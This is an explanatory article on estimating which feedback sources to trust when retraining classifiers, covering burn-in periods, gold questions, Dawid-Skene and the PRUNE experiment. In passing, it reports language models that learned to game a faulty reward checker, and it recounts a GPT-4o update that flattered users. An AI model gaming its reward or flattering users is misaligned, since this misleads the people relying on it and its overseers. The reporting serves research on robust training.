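# Learning which feedback sources to trust: trust estimation and burn-in periods

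## The problem of learning from sources of unknown reliability

Many machine-learning systems keep learning after release from corrections sent by users, hired annotators or other programs. Some of these corrections are wrong, and the operators rarely have known correct answers to check them against. Trust estimation means working out which sources' feedback should be used for training. A burn-in period is an initial stretch in which the system trains on feedback from every source, before it starts excluding any.

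*Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2019) starts from cases such as a support team that shares a mailbox. Software sorts each incoming email into a category (say "Tech failure", "Access request", "Billing" or "Wrong mailbox") and sends it to one member of the team. A member who thinks the category is wrong picks another, and the team periodically retrains the software on the relabelled emails. If a new hire misunderstands what "Access request" covers, she will replace correct labels with wrong ones, and because only one person sees each email, no colleague's label will contradict hers.

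The *learner* is the model trained on the feedback, here the email sorter. A *source* is anyone or anything that supplies feedback under a lasting identity, such as a person, a group or another program. In the *feedback-retrain loop*, the learner gives outputs, sources correct them, and the learner is retrained on the corrections. A *trust score* is the learner's current estimate of how reliable a source is, and a *filter* is the rule for accepting, down-weighting, inverting or rejecting feedback based on trust scores. The filter stays off during the burn-in period, although scores can already accumulate. Before any feedback arrives, the team may train the learner on a *seed set*, a small collection of examples with verified labels.

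*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of how developers train language models on human preferences, describes human feedback as noisy and subjective, and notes that it varies between annotators.

### Kinds of source

Suppose an email reads "The payments screen freezes when I log in", and the right category is "Tech failure".

| Source | Habit | Answer to this email |
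|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Gives the true category | "Tech failure" |
| Random | Answers without regard to the email | "Billing" today, perhaps "Access request" tomorrow |
| Confused | Makes the same mistake every time, such as swapping two categories | "Access request", as for every tech failure |
| Adversarial | Systematically opposes the truth, by intent or not | "Wrong mailbox", or any other label except the right one |
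| Changing over time | Shifts from one habit to another | "Tech failure" at nine, "Wrong mailbox" for everything by five |

*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) gives an exact way to distinguish random from adversarial sources when questions have two possible answers. Let α be the probability that a source says yes when the truth is yes, and β the probability that it says no when the truth is no. A source that ignores the item is equally likely to say yes in either case, so α = 1 − β and α + β − 1 is zero. This quantity is 1 for a perfect source and negative for an adversarial one. Anyone who identifies an adversarial source can make it useful by reversing its answers. If α = β = 0.1, for example, the source is right one time in ten, and reversing every answer makes it right nine times in ten. This works less well with four categories,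 because an adversary who picks freely among the wrong labels reveals only which label to rule out.

People are often confused about only some categories. A colleague who swaps "Tech failure" and "Access request" may label "Billing" perfectly, in which case a single trust score averages a good record with a bad one. The team also can't tell someone's motive from their answers alone. In *GPM* (2020), a statistical model of annotator behaviour, someone who inverts labels may have misread the task or may mean harm. The team can show the definitions again to someone who misread the task, but someone who means harm may adapt to whatever filter the team installs.

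The literature uses the word "spammer" for several of these types. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that some researchers define spammers by their randomness and others by their repeated patterns. It also points out that genuine annotators sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons. Raykar and Yu's definition covers both random and repetitive annotators, because someone who files every email under "Billing" ignores the truth as completely as someone who chooses labels at random. The two kinds are equally uninformative but not equally harmful, for a reason the next few paragraphs explain.

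A source's reliability can also change over time, and when it declines, an average over the source's whole record overstates how reliable it is now. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed only three annotators, but two of them gave steadily longer runs of the same label in later batches, a common sign of inattention.

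### Why consistent errors do more harm than random ones

Suppose five people correct the email sorter, each handling an equal share of the emails. One is reliable, and the other four choose at random among the four categories. Of the emails about actual tech failures, the reliable person labels a fifth correctly, and the other four label another fifth correctly by chance. "Tech failure" therefore gets 40% of the labels and each wrong category gets 20%. Because the correct label is twice as common as any other, a learner that fits the most common label will find it.

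Now suppose that two people are reliable and three swap "Tech failure" with "Access request". As before, 60% of the labels on tech failures are wrong, but now all the wrong labels are "Access request". "Access request" therefore outnumbers the correct label 60 to 40, and the learner learns to predict it for tech failures.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) derives the general rule. With c categories and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, an ideal classifier remains accurate until the share of wrong labels reaches (c − 1)/c, which is 75% for four categories and 90% for ten. If the errors are spread over only s wrong categories, the threshold drops to s/(s + 1). With a single wrong category it is 50%, however many categories there are. This is also why the person who answers "Billing" to everything is worse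 than the dice-roller, since all the errors fall on one label.

Errors can do damage well below these thresholds if they depend on the item's content. In simulations by Oyen and colleagues, accuracy dropped significantly with only 10 or 20% of labels wrong when the errors fell on the most clear-cut examples and always pointed to the most likely wrong category. A comparable source in the mailbox would misfile every email of one easily recognised type. Such errors can make up most of the labels for that type of email but only a small fraction of all labels.

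Experiments with real images support the claim that learners can tolerate random error. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) mixed 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits with every correctly labelled one, and a neural network still classified over 90% of clean test images correctly. It also tolerated errors that favoured some wrong labels over others, as long as the correct label remained the most likely by a small margin. But the network needed more correct data as the noise rose. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. A support team may never collect that many. Simple learners trained on modest amounts of data can suffer long before the correct label stops being the most likely, and Lockhart and colleagues saw substantial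 damage from one confused source in a pool of five.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that labelling error is often structured, although much of the machine-learning literature treats it as random. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that human mistakes in text classification correlate with features of the text, so a model can learn them as if they were part of the task. On the harder kinds of human error, measured performance appeared to rise with the error rate while true performance fell, because the test labels contained errors too. A team that evaluates its learner on its own users' labels could likewise mistake a decline in performance for an improvement.

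When a learner's own outputs determine which errors it meets, the consistency of an error does not by itself settle how much harm it does. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on arithmetic with an automatic checker that rewarded correct answers, and planted faults in the checker. Moderate random faults mostly delayed learning. A checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" drove accuracy to nearly zero, because the models learned to write answers that earned the reward without solving the problem. Yet a checker that consistently rejected correct answers in one particular format did little more harm than random faults, because the models learned to avoid the format. Errors therefore do the most harm when the learner can exploit them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such checkers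 and likewise concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Both papers concern automatic checkers, so their findings apply to a pool of human sources only by analogy.

Human ratings contributed to a well-known failure of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to the model on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, however, the company attributed the failure to several changes that together weakened its primary reward signal. A filter that looks for unusual raters would have found little to exclude if most raters preferred agreeable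 answers.

### What a source's answers can be checked against

A team can judge its sources best when it knows some of the true answers. It can then mix *gold questions*, items with a known answer, into the ordinary work and count how often each source gets them right. Raykar and Yu describe this as a common strategy in crowdsourcing, where companies pay large numbers of strangers for small labelling tasks. The team may also learn the true answer later, as when a hospital verifies a radiologist's reading. Either way, the score doesn't depend on the learner's current predictions. However, verifying answers takes labour, and sources spend time on items the team has already solved.

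When the correct answers aren't known, a team can have several sources judge the same item. Disagreement shows that at least one source is wrong, and statistical methods can estimate the true answers and each source's reliability together. Many of these methods assume that, given the true answer, sources make mistakes independently of one another. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of the field, warns that adversaries who coordinate their answers can be particularly damaging to such methods. Honest people who learned the job from the same faulty manual would also violate the independence assumption.

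Neither kind of check is possible in the mailbox. Each email gets only one opinion, so there can be no majority vote. Sources can still be compared, because each one labels many emails and other sources label similar ones. *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis* (2021) uses this for judgements of whether a text is positive or negative, with a neural network that models each annotator's bias even though each text has only one label. A simpler method is to have the learner predict each email's category and score each source by how often it agrees with the predictions.

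### The circularity

Scoring sources in that way measures them against the learner, which their own feedback has shaped. Suppose the seed set contained few tech failures, and the first version of the sorter files many of them under "Access request". A reliable member of staff corrects these, but each correction counts as a disagreement, so her trust score falls. A colleague who confuses the two categories leaves the labels alone, and his score rises. Once the filter is turned on, it discards her corrections and keeps his confirmations. The next version of the sorter makes the same mistake with more confidence, and the next round of scores favors him even more. Lockhart and colleagues suspected this kind of spiral in some of their runs.

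The loop can also improve the sorter. If the first version is right often enough, reliable sources agree with it more than others do, so the filter favours them and the sorter becomes better at judging sources. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how accurate the learner is when filtering begins.

More feedback of the same kind cannot show which sources are reliable, even with several opinions on each item. If three people label tech failures and access requests correctly and two swap the labels, the record is identical to one in which the two are correct and the three swap them. Telling these cases apart requires something from outside the record, such as a seed set, a few gold questions, or the assumption of a *reliable majority*, meaning that reliable sources outnumber those that are wrong in the same systematic way.

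A burn-in period is meant to start the loop in the right direction. The filter is off at first, so the reliable employee's corrections reach the sorter even while her score is low, and each score rests on more answers by the time the filter acts. But the confused colleague's feedback also reaches the sorter, which will later judge them both. The resulting damage, whether to the learner or to its trust scores, is called *early contamination*.

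### Other practices that resemble a burn-in period

Statisticians use "burn-in" in nearly the opposite sense. In Markov chain sampling, a computer approximates a probability distribution by drawing a long sequence of values, each depending on the one before. The early values still reflect the arbitrary starting point, so statisticians discard them and call them the burn-in. A feedback-retrain loop keeps its early data and trains on it, which is why early contamination can arise.

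*Warm-up* is more similar to a burn-in period. Researchers who train a network on a fixed dataset with some wrong labels often use all the examples for the first few passes and only then start selecting among them, because ordinary training tends to over-fit wrong labels later on. Results on warm-up are still indirect evidence about burn-in periods, because warm-up is followed by selecting examples rather than judging sources, and because a feedback-retrain loop receives new material every round instead of reusing a fixed dataset.

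A qualification test screens annotators before their work counts. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a project on paraphrases in news interviews, annotators completed a training session with quality checks, and the researchers excluded those who failed. A burn-in period excludes nobody at the start and needs no known answers, but it lets unexamined feedback into training. Annotators who pass a test or check may also later become less accurate. Mou and colleagues found nine annotators in an image-labelling dataset who had passed its official attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

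## Scoring sources against known answers and against each other

The simplest trust score is the share of gold questions (those with known answers) that a source gets right, so a source that answers 16 of 20 correctly scores 80%.

This share doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, point out that one good outcome in two and a hundred in two hundred both give 50%, although most people would be far more confident in the second figure. Suppose the support team wants to keep only people who are right at least 70% of the time. A newcomer has got one of two gold questions right, and a long-serving colleague has got a hundred of two hundred right. The newcomer could easily be a good labeller who made one mistake, but the colleague is almost certainly right less than 70% of the time.

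### Trust as a distribution

A common way to capture the difference is to treat a source's true accuracy as unknown and work out how likely each possible value is. Every accuracy between 0 and 1 starts out equally likely. After r right answers and w wrong ones, the probability density at accuracy x is proportional to xʳ(1 − x)ʷ. This is a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and w + 1, and its mean, (r + 1)/(r + w + 2), is the trust score.

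The newcomer and the colleague both have a mean of 0.5, but the chance that true accuracy exceeds 70% is about 22% for the newcomer and less than one in a million for the colleague. The team can exclude the colleague now and should give the newcomer more questions. Using the mean also keeps a lucky start from counting too much. Someone who gets her only gold question right scores 0.67 instead of 1, which is below the 0.89 of someone who got ninety out of a hundred right.

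Wang and colleagues add a second number, certainty, which runs from 0 to nearly 1 and measures how far the distribution is from the flat one that represents no evidence. By their formula, the newcomer's certainty is 0.19 and the colleague's is about 0.82. Certainty grows with the amount of evidence and shrinks when the evidence conflicts, so a newcomer who got both questions wrong would have a certainty of 0.38, twice that of one who got one right and one wrong.

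*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) uses this kind of uncertainty to decide when to look for more evidence. The model is for software agents that must choose which other agents to do business with. An agent's trust in a partner is the mean of the Beta distribution, and its confidence is the probability that the partner's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of that mean. With a margin of 0.1, one success in two dealings gives a confidence of about 30%, and 100 in 200 gives over 99%. If confidence is below a set minimum, the agent asks other agents for their counts of successes and failures with the partner and adds them to its own.

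Those advisers may be mistaken or lying, so TRAVOS checks each one against what happened later. If an adviser rates a partner at 0.7, the agent looks up earlier occasions when this adviser gave a rating between 0.6 and 0.8, and counts how often the partners then delivered. If they delivered about 70% of the time, the agent uses the adviser's counts almost in full. Otherwise it moves the adviser's opinion towards the flat distribution and shrinks large counts the most, so an adviser cannot gain influence by claiming thousands of observations.

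A support team could copy the first part of this directly, asking more gold questions when confidence is low instead of giving a verdict. It could copy the second part only if it later learned the true categories of some emails.

### What makes a good gold question

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied annotators who choose the better of two responses from a language model. They conclude that a gold question should have a highly certain answer and should look like the other questions. If people divide evenly over which response is better, a wrong answer could come from a careless annotator or from a thoughtful one with different tastes. And if a gold question stands out, annotators may take more care over it than over the rest.

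Answers that are certain are hard to find when the task is a matter of preference. Liu and colleagues select them using a reward model, a program trained to predict which response people will prefer, and keep the comparisons with the most confident predictions. On most of the six preference datasets they checked, the model's predictions matched the human labels for more than 90% of the most confident tenth of examples. They suggest that experts then review the selection, which seems wise because even confident predictions can be wrong.

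Liu and colleagues tested the result on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Some of the gold questions came from the reward model. The others carried an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option", a standard attention check in surveys that someone who skims can still notice. For each type, they compared accuracy on the remaining questions between annotators who got every gold question right and those who missed at least one. The gap was wider for the reward model's questions, which looked like ordinary work, so those questions were the better guide to who was labelling well.

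Annotators may also adapt to the test. Liu and colleagues analyse a model in which a company pays a bonus to annotators who pass the gold questions, and each annotator decides how hard to work. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty over who passes would shrink exponentially as the company added questions. But a precise test lets an annotator who is comfortably above the pass mark ease off until he is just above it. To keep him working at the level it wants, the company has to set the pass mark close to that level, where the result stays uncertain. The variance of the result then falls, at best, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. At that rate, increasing the number of questions from 25 to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

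The gold set also needs to cover every category, because a set of mostly billing emails would not reveal that a colleague confuses two of the other categories.

Sources can also learn to recognise the gold questions. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) note that a small pool of gold questions soon repeats, and that workers flag the ones they have seen. A larger pool is expensive, because people tend to use crowdsourcing when true answers are hard to get. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini exploited the limited size of the pool by building a browser plug-in and a shared server that let a group of workers share what they have seen and identify the gold questions. Randomising the questions or generating them by program did not defeat the tool. In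 their experiment, workers with the tool spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of the work rose. Less conscientious workers could take care only on the flagged questions, and their trust scores would then overstate the quality of the rest of their work.

Another option is *visible gold*, which shows the worker the correct answer after she answers a test question. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked workers to draw boxes around every face in a photograph and tried five established ways of improving the results, including bonuses and splitting up the task. Only visible gold helped. The best version, which adjusted the frequency of testing and attached consequences to the results, raised accuracy by about 7% over the baseline. Testing both at the start and at intervals kept quality up better than either did alone. In the mailbox, visible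 gold could correct the new hire's misunderstanding of "Access request", whereas hidden gold would only lower her score. However, a question can't be used to test her again once she has seen the answer.

### Estimating trust without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often observers made mistakes in patient records when the true facts were unavailable. Their method needs several opinions on each item. It estimates the answers from the sources and the sources from the answers, in turn:

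1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional answer.
2. Treat these answers as true and draw up a *confusion matrix* for each source, a table of how often the source gives each label when the truth is a given category.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item. The probability of a category is proportional to how common it is, multiplied by the matrix entry for each label that the item received.
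4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each item fractionally by the new probabilities, until the figures settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label the same twenty emails, half of them tech failures and half access requests. Ana is right on all twenty, and Ben and Cleo are each right on twelve. All three agree on six emails. Ben alone is wrong on another six, Cleo alone is wrong on six more, and on the last two Ben and Cleo make the same mistake, so Ana is the odd one out. Each of these four groups is split evenly between the two categories, so a single accuracy is enough to describe each confusion matrix.

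The majority vote is wrong on the two emails where Ana stood alone. Measured against that vote, she is right on 18 of 20 emails, or 90%, and Ben and Cleo are each right on 14, or 70%. For each of the two emails, if Ana is right, a 90% source is right and two 70% sources are wrong, which gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If she is wrong, the figure is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The probability that she is right is therefore 0.081/0.130, or 62%, so her answer is now favored over the majority's. In the second round, Ben and Cleo get only partial credit for those emails, so their scores fall and the probability that Ana is right rises.

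| | Majority vote | Round 1 | Round 2 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's accuracy | Not yet estimated | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Ben's and Cleo's accuracy | Not yet estimated | 70% | 63% | 60% |
| Probability that Ana is right on her two emails | 0% | 62% | 75% | 100% |

Later rounds bring all the figures closer to the truth, and Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". It is sure only in the sense that each round improves the fit to the labels. The process can still stop at an answer that is better than nearby answers but not the best overall, and where it stops can depend on where it started.

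Dawid and Skene's procedure started with a majority vote, which gives each source equal weight whatever its quality. This first step resembles a burn-in period, except that the procedure can simply replace its provisional answers in the next round, while a learner trained on bad feedback has already changed.

*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) shows why a starting assumption like this is necessary. Its system trains a software agent on yes-or-no feedback from several human trainers, with no correct answers to check against. Every trainer begins with a trust score of 0.5. In a calculation like the one for Ana, those scores would make every product the same, so both answers would be equally probable however the trainers voted, and no trainer's score would ever change. The system therefore blends the calculation with a weighted vote, which starts as a majority vote. The vote's share in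 the blend is the trainers' average uncertainty, so it shrinks as evidence builds up. In simulations, the blend was more accurate than either component alone. It assumes that more than half the trainers do better than chance.

### Why a confusion matrix is better than an error rate

*Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, by Ipeirotis, describes a project that paid crowd workers to rate websites as G (general audience), PG (parental guidance), R (restricted) or X (pornographic). One worker marked almost everything G. Comparing his ratings with those of nine other workers showed that he had rated over 99% of the pornographic sites G.

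By error rate alone, the lazy worker could have looked better than a conscientious one. If 85% of sites are G and 15% are X, someone who always answers G is wrong 15% of the time, while a conscientious worker who is right on 80% of each kind is wrong 20% of the time. The confusion matrix separates the two because it shows that the lazy worker gives the same answer whatever the truth is.

An error rate can also make a useful source look unreliable. Ipeirotis gives the example of a strict rater, the chief executive of AdSafe, who called most G sites PG and every PG site R. If 85% of sites are actually G and 5% are in each other category, this rater is wrong 73% of the time. But his errors are consistent enough to correct. The sites he calls PG are always G, and those he calls X are always X. Only his R ratings are ambiguous, since half of those sites are PG.

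Ipeirotis therefore converts each answer into the probabilities it implies for each possible true category, and scores a worker by how much uncertainty remains, relative to a worker whose answers carry no information. On this scale the worker who always answers G scores 0, and the strict rater scores about 0.8. A full matrix needs more data than a single accuracy figure because, with four categories, it has twelve independent entries to estimate for each source. If a source has labelled only a few items of a category, most of that category's row will be blank.

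### Where agreement misleads

In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, the procedure recovered because Ben and Cleo mostly made different mistakes. Their disagreements lowered their scores, so Ana's answer could outweigh theirs when they made the same mistake. But if both had learned the job from the same outdated manual and were wrong on the same eight emails, they would agree on all twenty. The majority vote would then give each of them an accuracy of 100% and Ana 60%, and step 3 would treat their answers as certain. Further rounds would change nothing. The estimates would fit the labels perfectly, even though the most accurate person on the team had the lowest score.

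Colluders can cause the same result on purpose. They could label most emails correctly to earn high scores, and give the same wrong label only on the few emails they care about. If they opposed everyone else on every email, they would soon have low scores.

Someone in a correct minority may know something the others don't. If Ana is the only one who has heard that password resets now count as access requests, she will disagree with her colleagues on every reset and lose trust for it. The procedure can identify a lone dissenter as correct, but only if the others' answers are inconsistent enough to show that they are unreliable.

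Teacy and colleagues tested this weakness in a simulated marketplace with twenty advisers, comparing TRAVOS with the Beta Reputation System (BRS), which ignores opinions far from the average. When half or all of the advisers lied, TRAVOS estimated the sellers' reliability at least as accurately as BRS. TRAVOS also improved as it built up a record of each adviser, while BRS, which keeps no such record, did not. When all twenty lied, though, both systems did worse than a consumer who rated every seller at 0.5. Agreement was a good guide when errors were random. When all twenty advisers were honest but noisy, BRS was slightly more accurate until TRAVOS had seen about ten outcomes per adviser, because random errors tend to cancel out in an average.

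TRAVOS gained its advantage over the liars by checking against outcomes, and a labelling team can use gold questions for the same purpose. Ipeirotis's software accepts gold labels from trusted people alongside the ordinary ones. In the case of the outdated manual, though, all three people would pass any gold question drawn from the twelve emails they agree on. Only the eight disputed emails can expose the mistake, and a method that selects questions with the most certain answers may well leave those out. A team that suspects a shared error should therefore have some of its disputed items verified as well, even though they make poorer tests of attention.

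### Conflicting preferences in language-model training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's procedure to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. For each comparison, several annotators read two responses to the same prompt and either choose one or declare a tie. Standard practice is to take a majority vote and discard the margin, so a response that wins by three votes to two counts as much as one that wins by five to zero.

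Reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO) estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator, covering the two responses and a tie. The average of the matrix's diagonal entries is the annotator's trust score. RGPO drops pairs for which a tie is the most probable answer, then weights the remaining pairs by how strongly the trusted annotators agree. The weight never falls below one half, so RGPO down-weights a contested pair but does not reject it.

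Huang and colleagues used two collections of human judgements. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them experts. The second collection is a part of HelpSteer2 chosen for its disagreements. It has 11,824 comparisons but no record of who made each judgement, so the researchers used a judgement's position in the list, from one to six, as a stand-in for the annotator. They trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three common methods of learning from preferences (DPO, SimPO and IPO). They ran each method with RGPO and without it, and the versions without it weighted all annotators equally. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

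RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. With Llama, DPO and MultiPref, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, which had cut Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard from 36.9% to 6.1%. RGPO brought it back up to 26.1%, still below where it was before any of this training. The other four results, all Qwen's, got worse by about one percentage point or less.

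Most of the improvement came from trust estimation. When the researchers removed it but kept the weighting, the Arena-Hard win rate for Llama with DPO fell to 42.5%, slightly below plain DPO, compared with 45.4% when they removed only the weighting. Part of the effect of trust estimation may come from discarding ambiguous pairs, because it raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%. The researchers also left out the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence, without estimating anyone's reliability. This raised the win rate to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard, but achieved much less on AlpacaEval 2.

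The experiments evaluate the trained models and not the trust scores, which the researchers had no true answers to check against. Some of the scores are doubtful. Most MultiPref annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and Huang and colleagues attribute most scores below 0.4 to annotators who had labelled very few comparisons. RGPO gives each annotator a single number, so a new annotator with a few unlucky labels can get the same score as one with a long record of bad labels. A measure of certainty like the ones in TRAVOS or Wang and colleagues' model would distinguish them. On HelpSteer2, the scores may not describe individual people. RGPO also estimates trust once, on a fixed dataset, before training starts, so the experiments provide little evidence about how it would work when feedback collection and retraining repeat and new sources keep arriving.

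### A stream of cases

*Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) deals with cases that arrive one at a time, as in a screening programme where each scan needs an immediate answer, and with experts whose reliability is unknown at the start. The method gives each expert a trust score equal to the mean of a Beta distribution, starting at 0.5. For each case, it consults two experts and calculates how probable their answer is, then adds experts one at a time while that probability is below a chosen threshold. After each case, it re-estimates every expert's record from all the labels so far, using a procedure like Dawid and Skene's.

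Under the formula, a case needs fewer opinions as trust grows. With four possible diagnoses and a threshold of 95%, an answer that two experts with scores of 0.5 agree on has a probability of 75%. A third such expert who agrees raises it to 90% and a fourth to 96%, so the case needs four opinions. Once two experts have scores of 0.9, their agreement alone gives over 99%. In the experiments, the method consulted many experts at first and far fewer soon afterwards. This early phase builds up evidence about every source, as a burn-in period does, but collecting several opinions on each case also protects the answers.

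Bary and colleagues compared the adaptive method with one that consulted a fixed number of experts on every case. On tweets about the weather, the fixed method needed twelve opinions per tweet to reach 88% accuracy, while the adaptive method needed six on average. Of the rules they tried for choosing experts, always asking the most trusted worked best on images of brain tumours, but it concentrated the work on a few people. A rule that also favoured experts with uncertain scores spread the work much more evenly, which gives a team more evidence about every expert.

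These tests used six neural networks in place of doctors for the tumour images, and crowd workers had labelled the tweets and a set of music clips. The method assumes that experts make their mistakes independently, so doctors who trained together and make the same mistakes could mislead it, as Ben and Cleo did with their manual. It also assumes that each expert's reliability stays constant, although the researchers suggest giving more weight to recent cases. It needs at least two opinions on every case, but the support team has only one for each email.

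## Scoring a source against the learner's own predictions

When each email gets only one opinion, the learner's own prediction can serve as a second. Lockhart and colleagues, a research team at the bank JP Morgan, built a filter on this idea and in doing so introduced the burn-in period to this setting. Their trust score for a source is

trust score = answers that match the learner's prediction ÷ answers given.

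Someone who has labelled 40 emails and matched the sorter on 30 of them scores 0.75.

The researchers call their procedure PRUNE. Documents arrive in chunks, and each chunk goes through the same steps:

1. The learner predicts a category for every document.
2. Each document goes to one source, chosen at random, who gives a category.
3. The learner compares its predictions with these answers and updates every source's trust score.
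4. The filter keeps all the answers from sources whose scores pass a test and discards the rest.
5. The learner continues its training on the answers that remain.

The filter accepts or rejects whole sources, so a trusted source's corrections get through even when they contradict the learner's predictions. Otherwise, the learner could only receive feedback that confirmed those predictions.

Lockhart and colleagues tried two tests for step 4. The threshold rule accepts any source that scores above a fixed number, and the mean rule accepts any that scores above the pool's average. Suppose five sources score 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.35. Their average is 0.67, so the mean rule drops the last one, while a threshold of 0.3 keeps all five.

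### The experiment

The learner was a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word appears in each category and picks the category that best explains a document's words. The researchers used two collections of text. Newsgroups has 2,335 messages from four online discussion groups, on medicine, computer graphics, Middle East politics and space. Reuters has 6,103 news articles in ten categories, and nearly half are about company earnings.

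The researchers divided each collection into ten chunks. The learner trained on the first chunk with its true labels, as a seed set, and received the other nine with feedback from five simulated sources. Each source therefore labelled about 47 messages or 122 articles per round. The researchers repeated every trial 100 times with the documents reshuffled. They compared the filter with two baselines: a learner that trained on every source's labels, and one that was told from the start which sources were reliable and trained only on theirs.

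The tests with random sources used the threshold rule, with a threshold of 0.3 and a burn-in period of three stages. The number of random sources in the pool ranged from one to four.

On Newsgroups, the filter's small improvement was within the margin of error. It had little room to help, because even the learner that trusted every source was almost unaffected by one random source, and average accuracy held up fairly well with three or four. On Reuters, when four of the five sources were random, the learner that trusted every source did much worse than the one with perfect knowledge, and the filter produced a clear improvement in stages 6, 7 and 8.

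Filtering leaves the learner with less feedback to train on. When only one source in five is reliable, a perfect filter discards about four fifths of the feedback. On Newsgroups, results varied more from trial to trial as the number of random sources grew, even for the learner with perfect knowledge. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that the shortage of training data was responsible.

A single confused source among four reliable ones did much more damage. On Newsgroups, this source labeled medicine as graphics and space as Middle East politics, and got the other two categories right. On Reuters, it labeled five categories "money-fx" (foreign exchange) and the other five "crude" (oil). The trusting learner's performance fell so much that the researchers did not try a pool with two confused sources.

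These experiments used the mean rule and no burn-in period. The filter beat the trusting learner from the start on both collections. It matched the learner with perfect knowledge on Reuters but not on Newsgroups. This may be partly because the Reuters source was easier to spot. Given the number of articles in each category, it was right only about 11% of the time, while the Newsgroups source was right about half the time.

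Lockhart and colleagues offer another explanation as a conjecture, based on the records of individual runs. When only one source in five is bad, the mean score is just below the reliable sources' scores, and in some runs the learner's early mistakes pushed a reliable source below the mean. Once the filter had dropped that source, the mistakes could compound in the spiral described earlier. By stage 8 the Newsgroups results had split into two clusters, and in a few runs the filter did worse than trusting every source. The researchers leave the problem to later work.

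### What the study shows about burn-in periods

The only direct evidence for the burn-in period is a remark by Lockhart and colleagues that, during their research, performance improved when the filter trusted everyone until after stage 3. They don't say by how much, and they show no comparison with runs that had no burn-in period or one of a different length. The runs in which the filter wrongly dropped reliable sources had no burn-in period, and the researchers did not repeat them with one, so the study doesn't show whether it would have prevented the failure. It is also unclear which rule those runs used, because the graph captions name the threshold rule and the text names the mean rule.

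A calculation from the study's settings suggests that waiting could have helped with random sources on Newsgroups. A random source there picks one of four categories, so it matches the learner's prediction a quarter of the time, however accurate the learner is. After one round of 47 answers, such a source has about an 18% chance of scoring above 0.3 by luck. By the fourth round, when the filter would first act after a three-stage burn-in, that chance has fallen to about 5%.

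The same calculation gives a different result for Reuters. With ten categories, a random source matches the learner only a tenth of the time and would almost never score above 0.3, even after a single round. A reliable source's score is close to the learner's accuracy, and a learner that called every article an earnings report would already be right 47% of the time. A filter with no burn-in period should therefore have sorted these sources correctly from the first round, and adding a burn-in period would mostly have let in random labels. The study found its clearest gain from filtering random sources on Reuters, but that gain is weak evidence for the burn-in period. The improvement the researchers noticed with a burn-in period may have come from Newsgroups, or from settings they tried but did not report.

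No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the experiment. The same team studied feedback from end users again in *SURF* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020), but they didn't test a burn-in period or cite the earlier study there.

### When agreement says little about reliability

SURF addresses a different weakness of the trust score. In the mailbox, a member of staff who agrees with the sorter's label does nothing, and PRUNE would count her silence as agreement. A colleague who is too busy to correct anything would therefore earn a perfect score and, under the mean rule, raise the threshold for everyone who makes corrections. The 2019 experiment avoided this problem because its simulated sources always answered.

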